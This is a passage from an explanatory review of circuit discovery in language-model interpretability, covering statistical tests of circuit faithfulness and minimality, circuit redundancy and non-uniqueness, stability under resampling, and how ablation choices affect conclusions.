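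If a circuit outperforms random circuits with the same number of edges, its size alone doesn't explain its performance. The search method might still find an equally good circuit in a network with random weights. Outperforming the circuits found in such networks rules this out, but it doesn't show that the method found the right circuit in the trained model.

Méloux and colleagues give a small example of how a wrong circuit can pass a faithfulness test. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit would mean choosing $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$, each of which omits half the mechanism. If an intervention forces $A$ to 1, the real network always outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$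 still outputs $X$. Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the network under all such interventions. Comparing a circuit with random edges or random weights would not reveal the problem.

Applying the random-weight test to circuits would also require a different measure of fit. A GPT-2 with random weights should have a logit difference near zero on every IOI sentence, and so should almost any part of it. Nearly every circuit in it would therefore be highly faithful by Shi and colleagues' measure, and a genuine circuit in the trained model would score worse than they do. The tester could instead measure the share of above-chance performance that a circuit recovers, or use one of the milder alternatives that Méloux and colleagues suggest, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the model.

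### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit can also beat random edges because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this by comparing each task's circuit with those for other tasks. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the components whose estimated effect on the answer was in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples.

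These circuits did well in a test much like partial necessity. For most tasks, setting the circuit's components to zero lowered accuracy more than doing the same to an equal number of random components of the same types from outside the circuit. But removing *another* task's circuit was almost as harmful. Li and Subramani subtract the average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits from the accuracy lost by removing the task's own:

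| Circuit made of | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG and RelP are fast methods for estimating each component's effect. Replacing components with their average values gave gaps of 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for blocks, similar to the gaps from replacing them with zero. The circuits were hard to tell apart because they shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

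Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But they varied greatly between examples. In the median example, about 4% of the neuron circuit belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks, depending on the method.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the six circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. Li and Subramani removed whole components, while removing an edge circuit can cut one connection of an MLP block and leave its others working. A circuit can also share parts with other tasks and still be correct. Li and Subramani point out that models may build many abilities from the same reusable parts, in which case those parts belong in the explanation of each. But a circuit made up mostly of shared parts does little to explain what is particular to its task. This would be easy to check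 for IOI and greater-than, since both circuits are in GPT-2 small. One could remove each circuit and measure the damage to the other task. Shi and colleagues do not report this experiment.

Researchers still use random edges as a control, but a circuit can far outperform them and still do much worse than the full model when the task changes. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that determine whether a model continues a sentence with a person or a thing. In four models, the circuits recovered 86 to 94 percentage points more of the behaviour than random edges did. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the expected kind of answer, the circuits were only 5% to 52% accurate, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

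### Running the tests, and misusing them

The *Circuitry* package, built on the interpretability library TransformerLens, runs the flexible tests. The user specifies a circuit, a dataset and an ablation method, and the package can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single A5000 graphics card. blei-lab also provides a script that runs every test on every circuit in the paper. Anyone writing their own version from the published pseudocode will need to correct a small error, because it computes the *proportion* of wins and then passes it to the binomial test as the *number* of wins.

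Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could use the tests for p-hacking, trying many analyses and reporting only those that give the desired result. This is possible because the tester chooses the source and size of the random circuits, the required win rate and the ablation method. Docstring, for instance, passes or fails the knockout test depending on where the random circuits come from. A circuit that should fail would still have a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent versions of a test, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Researchers could reduce the risk by fixing these choices in advance. They could also report results for random circuits of every size, as Shi and colleagues did for sufficiency.

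## How the paper was received and what later work means for circuits research

Shi and colleagues concluded that the published circuits fell short of the ideal but were far from random, and that researchers could improve them considerably, for example by removing unnecessary edges. They expected the tests to raise the quality of published circuits and so speed up research. They also warned that people using the tests to check an AI application could become too confident in a wrong account of the model. They thought existing methods already carried this risk.

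### Reception

Shi gave a half-hour invited talk on the paper on 14 December 2024 at the NeurIPS workshop Causality and Large Models. Hadad and colleagues cite the paper to support treating minimality as an important guarantee. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out that the paper tests only a fixed circuit. They instead study how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated.

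*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues as evidence that many published circuits "do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity". This wording is easy to misread because Shi and colleagues gave the names sufficiency and partial necessity to their lenient tests, which the discovered circuits mostly passed, while the failures came in the strict tests.

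The tests have not settled how to judge a circuit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, reported no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or minimal, and called for hypothesis-testing frameworks for circuits. Researchers still use the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits as references, but scores them alongside newly found circuits instead of assuming they are the best.

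### Does a task have only one circuit?

Mechanism localization requires that knocking out the circuit destroy the model's ability to do the task. A circuit can meet this requirement only if the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether circuits are unique, using networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR perfectly, and so did many of its subnetworks on their own. A single subnetwork could also have several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers leave open whether this is a problem. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but someone who wants to understand it might.

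Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. Their method searches for a circuit and then searches again while penalizing reuse of the same edges:

1. Give every edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. The higher the number, the more likely the edge is to be in the circuit.
2. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent so that the circuit does the task, has few edges, and leaves a complement that can't do the task.
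3. Call the resulting circuit $R$. Repeat the search with an extra penalty on the edges of $R$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac1{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma$ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each gave the right name on every sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the two circuits' combined edges. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is roughly twice the chance level, though still very small.

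However, accuracy is an easier standard than the faithfulness measure that Shi and colleagues used. A circuit gets a sentence right if it gives the correct name even a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, though the full model's margin may be much larger. A circuit can therefore be 100% accurate without matching the model's margins.

Chen and colleagues' results with another search method, Edge Pruning, suggest that it matters how strictly the behaviour is defined. When they optimized only for the task, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When they required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. The stricter definition allowed less variation between circuits, but it still didn't identify a single one.

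#### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues also repeated their IOI search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but a circuit of only those edges was more than 90% accurate. A search among them found a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate. It forms a single chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output.

Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the model must have other ways to do the task. It is unclear why removing a second edge disables them.

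The three-edge circuit may also do the task differently from the full model. Its attention head receives information from the prompt about what to copy but not about where to attend, so it should attend about equally to every word. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. If it does the same here, it would lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, favouring the right answer only because that name appears less often.

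When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the three edges from a new search, they found no circuit more than 80% accurate. They then split the task by the order of the names. In one half, the right answer is always the first name ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the other it is always the second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). For each half, they found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. But a circuit for only one half could succeed by always outputting the name in a certain position, without detecting which name is repeated.

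Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why many different circuits work. If each edge adds a small amount to the output, a circuit's output is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible sums grows very quickly with the number of edges. A set of 40 edges has about 138 billion subsets of size 20, and many of these must have almost the same sum. When the model scores the right answer far enough above the alternatives, small differences between sums don't change the answer. Under certain assumptions, they prove that several circuits with little overlap must exist, but the proof doesn't show that the model relies on each of them in normal operation.

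They think the circuits that circuit discovery finds are meaningful and affect the model's behaviour. But they see each circuit as one of many ways to produce that behaviour, and think researchers should stop treating any of them as *the* mechanism.

#### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges may still work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, running the search three times per model on each of five sets of tokens. Four of the sets ranged from rare to common tokens, and the fifth was a control that mixed them.

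The circuits were less specialized than they looked. Those for rare tokens, for example, were larger and had edges that the others lacked, but these extra edges also helped with common tokens, and internal signals could be swapped between rare-token and common-token inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Removing components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuit analysis correctly found structural and functional differences.

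These results agree with Chen and colleagues' more than the two titles suggest. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little in common, but the 11 edges that their IOI circuits shared accounted for most of the circuits' performance. In both studies, only a small part of the edge list was stable from run to run.

*Explanation Multiplicity* is evidence against generalizing from this. It found that circuits obtained with different defensible choices of search objective, ablation method and other settings were functionally uncorrelated. Their agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study covered one model and one task, but it varied much more of the analysis than Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

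### What redundancy does to the strict tests

If a model has several mechanisms for doing a task, a correct description of one of them can fail the strict tests, and how it fails depends on how the mechanisms combine.

Suppose two routes each add about 2 to a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only one route always chooses the right name, but it scores below the model on every sentence, so it fails the equivalence test. It also fails the independence test if the other route's contribution varies between sentences, because that contribution is part of the model's score. A circuit with both routes can pass all three tests. These results are right, because each route supplies only about half of the model's logit difference.

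Suppose the second route is a backup that takes over only when the first is disabled. A circuit with only the first route can pass the equivalence test, but it is likely to fail the independence test because its complement can still do the task. Adding the backup fixes this, but the larger circuit then fails the minimality test because the backup makes up for the loss of any edge in the first route. Neither circuit passes all three tests, even though both describe real mechanisms in the model. A researcher who sees only the failures can't tell whether the model has a backup or the circuit was badly drawn.

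It is not known how much of the IOI circuit's failure is due to this kind of redundancy. GPT-2 small has backup heads, but Chen and colleagues' two circuits don't behave like a main circuit and its backup. The complement of the first contains 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges, yet that complement chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are crucial, or other edges in the complement interfere. Researchers could investigate by searching the complement of the published IOI circuit for a second circuit that does the task. If there is one, the failed independence test reflects redundancy; otherwise, the published circuit is more likely to be incomplete.

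Experiments on small groups of neurons show that redundancy varies from one input to another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that take two steps to answer, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". In 28 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause this change alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern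 needs confirmation.

#### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A task can also involve different mechanisms for different inputs. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) began by creating such a task from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On their scale, 1 means a circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It had simply combined edges from the separate addition and box circuits, which was not apparent from its scores.

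They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

This affects the minimality test, which averages an edge's effect over the whole dataset. If an edge is essential for 5% of sentences and irrelevant to the rest, its average effect is a twentieth of its effect where it matters, so the test could label it unnecessary. Running the test separately on each type of sentence would help if the researcher knows how to group the sentences. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples automatically by which edges seem to matter for each.

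### Stability under a changed setup

Shi and colleagues kept the original experimental setup for each circuit, but they acknowledged that circuits are not robust to changes in this setup and that conclusions can differ significantly between setups. By 2024, Miller and colleagues had already found that common faithfulness measures depend on how researchers carry out the evaluation, as Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) recount in *Certified Circuits*. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (July 2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. They found that the IOI and docstring circuits sometimes failed to behave like the model even on ordinary sentences from the original tasks, and an average over a dataset can hide such failures.

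Méloux and colleagues later measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search on slightly different data. They used EAP-IG, a fast search method, on three tasks and three models: GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one procedure, the bootstrap, they made 100 new datasets of the same size as the original by drawing examples from it at random, with repeats allowed. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

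| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean share of outputs that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. The circuits were unstable partly because an edge's importance varies between sentences. Even when Méloux and colleagues computed it exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often about half its mean. Faster approximations added noise.

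Changing the method had larger effects. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet had similar error rates of 19% and 20%.

Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the variation may come from small samples or approximation errors, which better methods could reduce. Instability therefore doesn't prove that many correct circuits exist. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This check would complement the tests by Shi and colleagues, whose p-values don't account for uncertainty about which edges belong in the circuit. A researcher could repeat the search on resampled data, test every resulting circuit and report how many pass.

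Anani and colleagues build stability into the search itself. They run a search method many times, each time on a random part of the dataset, and keep only the edges that it selects consistently. If each example has probability $p$ of being left out of a run, and an edge must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, they prove with high confidence that the decision to include it will survive up to

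$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, for example, that is five changes. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI and greater-than, their circuits used up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy.

But a stable circuit can be incomplete. If half the runs select one working route and half select another, neither will reach the threshold and the method will leave both out. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, not to the ablation method.

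Yavuz shows why the ablation method matters. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a model with 600 million parameters reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably carried no information about which city was correct, something the comparison with random neurons had not revealed.

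### Larger models and newer kinds of circuit

The four discovered circuits that Shi and colleagues tested date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest model they come from, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters. Later studies have examined models up to about 65 times larger, but with different tests. Stability was lower in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, which is a reason not to assume that the original results hold at larger scales.

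Researchers now also describe circuits in terms of individual neurons or learned features instead of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Some of these descriptions, called attribution graphs, trace how a model handles a single prompt. The equivalence and independence tests need scores from many inputs, so researchers can't apply them directly to a single prompt. Researchers would first have to show that the same graph describes the model's behaviour on a range of similar prompts.

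Another approach is to change the model so that its circuits are easier to test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. Nineteen of the resulting circuits were small enough for the researchers to test every subset of their edges. This can rule out a smaller combination of edges that also works, which testing edges one at a time can't do. However, the result applies to the retrained model, and the original may have done the task differently.

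### Better measurement or a different picture?

One interpretation of this evidence is that circuits are useful approximations and researchers need better ways to measure them. Published circuits far outperform random ones, and repeated searches often share a small core that produces most of the behavior. Some of the instability comes from noisy estimates, which Anani and colleagues have shown how to filter out. Standard benchmarks also make it easier to tell which search methods work. *MIB* (2025), which compares methods on common tasks and models, reports greater confidence that the field has made real progress. On this view, failing a strict test is a reason to improve the circuit.

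The other interpretation is that we should not expect a model to do a task in one small, separate part. If many different sets of edges can produce the same behaviour, finding one shows that this circuit can do the task, but not that the model relies on it more than on the others. Better measurement would not solve this, and a search that always returned the same circuit might just be consistently selecting one of many. The overlap between circuits for different tasks also supports this interpretation. A better description might cover a family of circuits, or identify steps in the computation that many sets of edges can carry out.

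The evidence counts more strongly against the idea that each task has a unique list of edges than against the circuit hypothesis itself. Shi and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that models implement capabilities through small subnetworks, which allows for more than one subnetwork per task. The requirement that removing a circuit destroy the ability is much harder to reconcile with this redundancy.

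Researchers could decide between the two interpretations by testing whether different circuits for the same task make the same predictions about new inputs and interventions. If they do, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the circuits are probably different descriptions of one mechanism. If they make conflicting predictions and each is right only some of the time, a single small circuit is a poor description of how the model does the task.
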